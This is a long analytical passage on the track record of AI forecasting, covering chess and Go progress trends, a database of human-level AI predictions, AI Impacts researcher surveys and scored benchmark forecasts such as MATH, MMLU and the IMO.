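Simple arithmetic on known ratings would have produced a better forecast than the experts did in 1984, when they were still arguing about whether a program would ever match the best human players. A program had reached average tournament strength, a rating of around 1500, in 1966, and Belle had passed 2200 in 1983, a gain of about 41 points a year. The highest rating any human had then achieved was Bobby Fischer's 2785. At the same rate, a program would close the remaining 585 points in 1997. The exact match with the actual year is luck, because the estimate moves to 2000 or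 1995 if the 1966 program was really 100 points stronger or weaker than 1500. But the method would still have given a useful date thirteen years ahead.

The same arithmetic would have told Simon and Newell that they were asking for too much, if anyone had been rating programs in 1957. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charts a rise from about 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, which is 46 points a year. To produce a champion in ten years, programs would have had to gain about 190 a year. (The early part of the chart is doubtful, since AI Impacts looked for Moravec's sources and did not find them.)

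After Deep Blue's victory, in an article subtitled *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) worked out which forecasters of the previous two decades had come close, and how close. He compared their educated guesses with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions that machines examined per second and one from their yearly gain in rating. He then used the results to ask whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Because Levy made the comparison after the match, it can show whether the win fitted the trend, but not whether anyone would have trusted the trend beforehand.

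His caution about Deep Blue was reasonable, because six games are a small sample. If about half of all games are draws, a simple model gives a player equal to Kasparov a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and a player 100 rating points weaker a 10% chance. Chess programs usually took about two years to gain 100 points. The date of Deep Blue's victory therefore depended partly on luck and on IBM's willingness to pay for a rematch.

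Whether a forecast was right also depended on what counts as beating the champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that the best program's rating overtook the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 against Kasparov's record of 2851. A 1990 prediction that a computer would be the best player in the world by 1998 would have been right by the match result but eight years too early by the ratings. The ratings comparison is a little uncertain, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

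The steady rise continued after Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the top rating from 1984 to 2018 on the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. Assuming a straight-line trend, AI Impacts found no sudden jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and came when the association brought in faster computers at the same time as a strong new version of Rybka. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia without checking them, but copying errors are unlikely to produce a steady trend over 34 years.

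### Why hardware was not enough

The gain from faster computers in chess depended on better ideas about search. Moravec credits a "handful of good ideas" and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. With alpha-beta pruning, at six positions per ply, ten million times the speed adds nine plies, or 1,800 rating points by the 200-point rule. Without pruning, at 38 positions per ply, the same speedup adds only 4.4 plies and fewer than 900 points. Diminishing returns make both totals too high, but the comparison between them is fair. Later programs pruned harder still, and Regan describes methods with which each extra ply less than doubles the search.

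Programmers also had to build more chess knowledge into the machines. In their half of the article by Seirawan and colleagues, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that knowledge explained most of Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches with Kasparov. Its speed had only doubled in that year, which added less than half a ply to its search depth, yet grandmasters noticed that it now played differently in different kinds of position. Simon had a stake in this conclusion because his own chess programs had imitated the selective way people search. The grandmasters' observations are better evidence for it than the change in score from 2–4 to 3.5–2.5, which could easily be chance.

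Later engines provide stronger evidence of this because people can run them again. Regan mentions an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

In 2021 an amateur experimenter tried to measure how much of the recent progress in computer chess came from faster hardware and how much from better software. He played a 2013 version of Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, against a 2021 version, giving the older one extra thinking time to simulate a faster computer. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. He estimated that a good home computer had become about eight times faster between those years, and eight times as much computation gained the older version 189 rating points. That was half the total gap between the versions on one rating list (379 points)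 and 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests (631 points). He concluded that computing power explained 30–50% of recent progress, and better software the rest.

These percentages probably overstate hardware's share. Both gaps come from tests in which the two versions run at the same speed, so they measure only the improvement in software. The total progress from 2013 to 2021 should be the software gap plus the gain from faster computers. Hardware's share is then 189 of 568 points (33%) using the first gap, and 189 of 820 (23%) using the second.

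The experimenter tested only fast games and compared versions of one engine, and testing an engine against its own earlier versions tends to exaggerate progress. The split also changes with the period. When he ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, on a modern machine some 200 times faster, it gained 274 of the 1,215 points that separated its old rating from Stockfish's, or about 23%. The experiment also gives little direct evidence about the decades before 1997, when machines searched less deeply and each extra ply was worth more.

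So a forecaster who relied on the rating trend was counting on programmers to keep having ideas. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, chess was mostly grind, but it included a steady supply of small insights. The rating series is useful because it reflects the combined effect of hardware and software, so a forecaster can extend the line without predicting the next idea. A forecaster who tracked only computer speed would have missed much of what drove the programs' progress.

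### Go, where the trend broke

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Two months after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why the methods that had worked in chess were failing at Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that computers might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person who took up the game could beat every existing program within a few months.

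The article gave two technical reasons. First, a Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess, so a computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look 14 plies ahead. Second, nobody knew how to score the positions at the end of such a search. Chess programs can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and a single move can lead to the capture of a large group that looked safe.

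The number of possible moves in Go attracted more attention than the difficulty of judging positions, but the difficulty of judging positions mattered more. At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of moves to consider at each ply to about its square root, which is 6 for chess and 14 for Go. Doubling a computer's speed therefore adds 0.39 of a ply in chess and 0.26 in Go. If deeper search had made Go programs stronger at the same rate per ply, progress would have been about a third slower, far short of a century's delay. But a program that cannot distinguish good positions from bad ones gains little by examining more of them. Hut and the programmers the newspaper interviewed were right that the methods used for chess would not work for Go. As late as 2014, according to the American Go Association, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team called computer chess techniques "pretty useless"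 for Go.

Others still expected brute-force search to succeed at Go. ChessBase's *Forget chess* predicted in 2002 that a "number-crunching brute force solution" was much more likely to come first than a program with something like intuition. Five years later Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that a machine searching a trillion positions a second would probably play Go at the highest level. insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?* (2007) quotes him calling this a "gut feeling". He expected a machine to win within about ten years, and one did, but it was not the kind he had described. A scoring rule such as the Brier score would give him full credit for the date even though his reason was wrong.

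A new method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, had changed the rate of progress around 2006. To judge a position, the program plays many games from that position to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how often each side wins. It then repeats the process, spending more time on the moves that have done well so far. Nobody has to write a formula for scoring unfinished games, because the program scores only finished ones, and the rules of Go determine the winner. This removed the obstacle that had made faster computers nearly useless. Communications of the ACM reported that programs that had recently struggled against amateurs could now play near the level of the best professionals on a small 9-by-9 board, but played only a decent game on the full board.

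By 2014 the leading Go program, Crazy Stone, could beat a top professional if it started with four extra stones. Its developer, Rémi Coulom, had helped invent Monte Carlo tree search. After one of these handicap matches, a journalist asked him when a machine would win on equal terms. "I think maybe ten years," he replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Crazy Stone lost an even match to a strong German amateur that same year, so his estimate did not look pessimistic. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reported that experts had expected it to take at least ten years.

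In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. *Computer Go* reports that in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, four games to one, losing only the fourth. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. Coulom's estimate was about eight years later than the Lee match, and Hut's was about eighty years later. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut said in a 2016 article carried by the Deccan Herald.

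AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal values. One network had learned which moves strong players tend to choose, so the search could skip most of the 200 possibilities. Another estimated who would win from the position alone, which supplied the missing scoring method. DeepMind trained them on both records of human games and games that AlphaGo played against itself.

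In 1997, forecasters had almost no trend from which to estimate when a Go program would beat a top professional, because programs were weak and faster hardware barely helped them. Progress sped up in 2006, and by 2014 there was enough of a trend for a rough forecast. Each handicap stone corresponds to roughly one amateur rank, so the best program was about four ranks short of a top professional. A forecaster who assumed that programs would gain one rank a year would have predicted 2018, and one who assumed half a rank a year would have predicted 2022. Coulom's forecast of ten years implied 0.4 of a rank a year. All of these dates were a few years too late, because neural networks raised the rate of progress to two ranks a year or more, but they were still much closer than a forecast of a century.

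Chess programs also needed new ideas, but unlike in Go, no single idea between 1966 and 1997 changed the trend very much. A forecaster in 1984 could not have been sure that this would continue. If somebody had discovered a far better method for chess in 1986, the calculation that gives 1997 would look as naive as a chart of Go programs from the 1990s.

The forecasts in both games are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that were strikingly right or wrong. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, for instance, is an entry in an online collection that explains why each prediction failed. Hut's forecast of a century made a better newspaper quotation than a noncommittal answer would have, and Kurzweil's admirers had more reason to repeat his chess forecast once it had come true. Nobody kept a list of everything chess programmers predicted in 1975. The choice of games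 is biased too, because machines eventually won at both chess and Go, and a study of famous victories leaves out contests that machines kept losing. The errors in the table therefore show how wrong informed people could be, but averaging them would not estimate the error of a typical forecast.

### What the victories revealed about general intelligence

Many people cared about these games because they thought playing well required general intelligence. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Computer scientists had once said similar things about chess.

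Deep Blue did not fit that expectation well. Kasparov later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, that it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Simon and Munakata were more impressed by its chess, but they too thought computers remained far behind people in complex everyday surroundings. The clearest evidence came from Go, where Deep Blue's methods were almost useless and programmers needed nearly twenty more years and a different approach to win. If Deep Blue's victory had required a general ability to reason about strategy, its methods should have been of some use in Go too.

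This helps to explain why chess was easier to forecast than people in 1957 or 1973 supposed. They had assumed that a machine would first need to understand chess as a human does, and nobody could have put a date on that. Once engineers found a way around the problem, a forecaster could date the victory by following speed, search depth and ratings. This required no view on how the mind works, which is why the forecast was accurate about chess but uninformative about general intelligence.

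AlphaGo's methods carried over better. Later in 2017 DeepMind announced a version that had learned Go entirely by playing against itself. A successor, AlphaZero, used the same approach to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi too, and its creators put its chess rating just below 3500. Mastering three games with one learning method is better evidence of generality than mastering a single game. But all three games have exact rules, no hidden information and a result that a computer can determine at once, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every outcome. There is no comparable simulator for learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty, and forecasters could not tell from AlphaZero's results how much harder it would be to learn without one.

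## Published predictions and researcher surveys

Judging how well forecasters usually do requires collecting predictions systematically, including the dull ones, rather than relying on the memorable forecasts about chess and Go. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) searched the literature from 1950 onwards for predictions about AI in general. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in 2012 and concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet, but some of their other results still hold.

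### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Some forecasters named a year, others gave a range, and a few described machines slightly below human level or far above it. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median estimate from a group of experts. If someone had dated only superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline or the end of a range.

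This method discards most of the information in a cautious forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, found a 1977 article in which John McCarthy guessed the work still needed would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule would turn that into a prediction for 2229, although McCarthy was plainly telling the reporter that he did not know.

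The 95 dates often differed by fifty years between forecasters, and those up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years. Later forecasters agreed with one another no more closely than earlier ones, although they might have if evidence about the date had been building up.

The one pattern was that 34 of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the forecaster's career. I. J. Good's predictions fit the pattern. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted the intelligence explosion for 1978, 16 years ahead. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, which was 24 years ahead and 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

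Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012, and took this as a warning about the newer ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group had to consist of fairly short-range forecasts.

Another popular theory, the Maes–Garreau law, has little support in the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied. It holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death.

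### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. The two groups looked nearly identical, with 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others placing AI 16–25 years away. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, only one for how the forecaster reached the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions have the entry "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

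The "expert authority" group included experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts who offered a calculation went in the other group. As a result, Good, Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and two other well-known forecasters each appeared in both groups. These five account for only a little over a tenth of the data, but Grace also found people in the wrong group, such as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter among the supposed non-experts. The comparison therefore shows very little about expertise. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the comparison and so has the same fault.

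Grace did not have time to classify everyone afresh, but she published a rougher breakdown that Armstrong had made from the same collection:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' predictions look more like those of futurists, many of whom have never built an AI system, than those of other AI researchers. We would not expect this if technical knowledge led people towards a particular date. The likely reason is selection, since someone who thinks that AGI is a century away will probably work on something else, and someone who finds the future of AI dull will not become a futurist. Each group is small, and the table shows only what people predicted, so we cannot tell from it who was more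 accurate.

The collection is also narrower than its size suggests. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals from an edited version of it. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the predictions belonged to some of the same social circles. If they had known more people in machine learning, they might have found quite different predictions, so the cluster at twenty years may partly reflect whom they knew.

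### What early forecasters said

Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings and in some face-to-face services. His forecast for 1980 was still wrong, but it was less sweeping than the quotation suggests.

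*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and his denial is easy to believe because the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had been over-optimistic in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

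In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI were asked when machines would reach adult human level. 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Simon's and Minsky's predictions made the field look far more confident than it was, perhaps because doubters had less reason to publish a date.

In the early 1980s, the field's next wave of excitement was about expert systems, much narrower programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on comparing computers with the brain, and concluded that the hype of those years was mostly about commercial software. Forecasters' narrower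 claims could still be badly inflated, and in 1984 senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and that an "AI winter" might follow.

### Specific and sweeping predictions by the same person

It is hard to compare one person's specific prediction with another's sweeping one, because the two people may differ in skill. Several of the case studies by Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem, because in each of them the same person made both kinds of prediction.

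Hubert Dreyfus's specific criticisms held up much better than the general conclusion he drew from them. In 1965, besides warning accurately about ambiguous language, he wrote that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital machines. Digital computers later translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

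In his 1980 paper on the "Chinese room", the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in the language by following written rules. He argued that a program could behave perfectly without understanding anything, and no test of behaviour could refute that. Searle made no forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues drew checkable predictions from the intuitions behind his argument. One was that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated labelled symbols, would not lead to general intelligence. That approach did decline, though its decline does not show that Searle was right about understanding.

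Ray Kurzweil provides the largest test. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could, working through the statements in random order. The volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 judgements:

| Judgement | Share |
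|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues considered a 42% success rate impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. That is hard to judge, since nobody gave the volunteers a comparison list of predictions made in 1999 by an ordinary well-informed engineer. Assessments that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147. A later independent reader checked a list of his predictions on Wikipedia and found 7% of them accurate. Part of the gap between 94% and 7% comes from using different lists, but part also comes from differences in grading.

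Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns* is much broader than his forecasts of gadgets, since it is meant to cover the evolution of life as well as technology and computing. Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by imagining small changes to the past. A meteor could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a worse plague could have stopped the Renaissance, yet the law requires both complex life and the Renaissance to have appeared roughly when they did. Armstrong and colleagues thought the law was almost certainly wrong. However, they could not find a comparably plausible accident that would have stopped computers from improving exponentially in the last fifty years, as long as technological civilisation survived. The part of the theory about computing is therefore robust, and Kurzweil's better predictions probably owe most to it, but his prediction of a singularity in 2045 also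 depends on the broader theory.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask and everyone answers the same question. Grace has led all four of AI Impacts' surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The questions hardly changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the predicted dates are reasonably comparable.

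AI Impacts asked about both HLMI and the *full automation of labour*, the point at which people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the pooled forecast for each reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
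| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Late 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 answers, then removed some from people who should not have been on the list. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts got its names.

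Nine in ten people did not answer, so the respondents might be unusually excited or worried about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the researchers' observable characteristics, but the check could not cover the opinions of people who never replied.

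The expected date of HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and the wait fell from 45 years to 18. Good's predicted date, by contrast, kept moving later. Most of the change came between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which was taken after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. (Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date as 2059, while Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 survey's date of 2047 as 13 years earlier, which implies 2060.) The researchers were right to update on new evidence, but a forecast that can move by more than a decade in little over a year was never precise to within a decade. The new wait of 18 years also falls within the range that earlier forecasters favoured for no good reason.

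### HLMI in 2042, full automation in 2098

In the late-2024 survey, full automation of labour is forecast for 56 years after HLMI, although the definitions imply that it should be possible as soon as HLMI exists, or earlier. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation. Slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap, because AI Impacts asked when automation would be feasible.

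Respondents may have understood an occupation as more than a set of tasks. A surgeon also takes responsibility for the patient, and a teacher has to be someone children will listen to. Some respondents may also have thought about laws, trade unions or customers, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. These readings would lead to later predicted dates for full automation, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of half a century. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and wording explain part of it.

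AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. A consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers either way, but *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the raw answers from 2023 differed. When respondents had to name a year, their median was a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years. When they had to name a probability, the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

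The larger gap appears in both forms of the question. Respondents asked for a year gave a median wait of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of full automation. Respondents asked for a probability gave a median chance within 20 years of 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. So the gap must come from asking about occupations instead of tasks, or from the questions asked just before.

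Those earlier questions may affect the answers a good deal. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked about particular occupations, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date, while someone who only reads the words "every task" may picture capable machines in general and give an earlier one.

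A rough calculation shows that this difference could be big enough. Suppose a respondent expects a typical occupation to become automatable around 2042, and the dates for 100 occupations vary independently around that year with a standard deviation of 20 years. On average, the last of the 100 dates falls about 2.5 standard deviations after the mean, which puts full automation around 2092. If the respondent thought of typical work when asked about HLMI and of the last job when asked about full automation, the two answers would be fifty years apart even though the respondent's view of technology hadn't changed. The numbers are invented, and the dates for real occupations would not be independent, but the mechanism seems plausible.

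If this explanation is right, the later date deserves more weight, because both definitions depend on the last item. Yet Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often. The claim that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in 2042 is based on only one of two answers that cannot both be right.

Framing affects answers about a single familiar occupation as well as answers to broad questions. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to replace a retail salesperson. When respondents had to name a probability, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. When they had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave a year earlier than 2043.

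### How a survey produces a single date

Each date in the table is the year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not the answer of a typical researcher. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each respondent's points to get a probability for every year, then averages those probabilities across respondents.

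The curve it has used, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable numbers and often cannot pass through all three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Such errors matter little once thousands of curves are combined. Adamczewski tried a more flexible curve that matches every point exactly, and the pooled dates barely changed.

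The method of averaging matters much more. If five people estimate the chance of full automation by 2100 as 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 100%, the mean is 40% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar split in real estimates of full automation by 2080 and 2100. One large group of respondents was near zero and another was near certainty, and few gave estimates close to the mean or the median.

Averaging also gives the most sceptical respondents a lot of influence over the later dates. If a quarter of respondents think an event will never happen, the mean probability can't exceed 75%, however sure the others are. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of full automation reached 20% in 2051 and about 50% in 2110, but did not reach 80% until 2843. Because of this effect, the 2843 date is not a meaningful forecast.

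Adamczewski preferred taking the median and combining the questions about tasks and occupations, though he had very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. For the 2023 survey, his method gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the two questions is also a compromise that puts a date between two contradictory answers without finding out which respondents had misunderstood. His advice to report a range of years, along with the spread of opinion, is easier to accept. The middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

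### Narrow milestones and what happened

The surveys also ask about dozens of narrow tasks, and some of the predicted dates have passed. If bounded milestones are easier to forecast, the accuracy of those predictions should show it.

The forecasts from the 2016 survey have a mixed record. Respondents expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade by about 2026, but ChatGPT was doing this by early 2023, roughly three years sooner. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. Their worst miss on a clearly defined test was the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students. The median date for matching the best entrants was about 2050. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 system had scored 118 out of 120 on the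 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The forecast was about 25 years too late, an error as large as many in the database of predictions about human-level AI.

Even there, a critic could object that the system took the test after the event, with far more computation than a student's brain could supply. Forecasts for other milestones are even harder to judge. Respondents expected that by about 2022 a program working from video of the screen would beat the best players at the video game *StarCraft II*. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked players, but it received information from the game in a different form, and its results did not establish that it could beat the very best. DeepMind then moved on to other work, so it is unclear whether another year of effort would have met the condition.

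Nobody made a serious public attempt at some of the tasks, such as beating the best Go players after training on no more games than a human professional plays in a lifetime. Once AlphaGo had won, companies had little reason to pay for a slower way of winning. AI Impacts asks when a task will be feasible, so a forecast isn't wrong just because nobody attempted the task, but nobody can score it either. Leaving out such tasks would bias the results, because laboratories tend to attempt the tasks they think they can do.

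The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to several more practical milestones, including building a website that processes payments and fine-tuning a large language model (training it further on chosen examples). The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also lists writing a song that people could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents already build working websites from written instructions, so the payment site milestone appears to have been met, perhaps early. But a bank's security team and a hobbyist would set different standards for the site, and whether the song passes depends on whether the listeners are fans, critics or people with the radio on in the background.

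In late 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry, and in July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials open since 1939. If either problem counts as major, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

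Others use a stricter standard. The Decoder reported that AI had not solved any problem in "Major Advance" or "Breakthrough", the two hardest categories of a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. It also reported that AI had not solved any of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. After that report, in September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, the subject of one of the six problems.

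The Clay institute will consider awarding the prize only after at least two years have passed since a solution appeared in a recognised publication and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI's result therefore cannot meet that standard before late 2028, even if it is correct. AI Impacts pooled its 2024 respondents' answers into one median, whether they were thinking of a Millennium problem, which may take years to settle, or a problem like the Jacobian conjecture, which is already settled.

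## Scored forecasts of tests and competitions

Many milestones in the AI Impacts surveys were hard to score because the questions didn't specify what would count as success. Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters more exact questions, usually about the best score that any AI system will reach on a named test by a named date. Most of these forecasts were too low, some of them by a wide margin, which suggests that a clear definition is not enough to make an event easy to forecast.

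### Scoring a probability

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that three years earlier, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts had given it 8.6%. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

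The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. Their expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster cannot avoid *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is, but can reduce (*q* − *p*)² to zero by reporting *p*. Other rules that reward reporting *p* penalize confident mistakes more. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is 3.8 for the superforecasters, 2.5 for the experts and 0.7 for the person who said 50%.

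One result is weak evidence about calibration, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Suppose a kind of event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 60% will score worse than one who always says 70%, but only by 0.01 per question on average, while luck makes the difference vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question. It would take roughly 340 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, and nobody has settled that many questions about AI tests.

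For a test score, organisers usually ask for percentiles instead of a single probability. A forecaster whose 75th percentile is 40% sees a one in four chance that the best score will be above 40%. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about half of all results should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four AI tests through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The two best known were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach on each test by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

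The forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the first year's results were in the far upper tail of the predicted range. Nearly all the progress on MATH came from one language model, Minerva, which raised the best score from 7% to 50%. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one of the forecasters complained that Hypermind's website had limited how wide a range people could enter. He still thought there was a 90% chance that, without that limit, 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile.

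Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected less progress. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much more accurate. The best MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, where thousands of people make predictions, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5% at a time when, by Steinhardt's estimate, combining two existing systems could already have scored 74.2%.

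Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had named most of the ways the MATH score later improved, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

### The 2022 tournament

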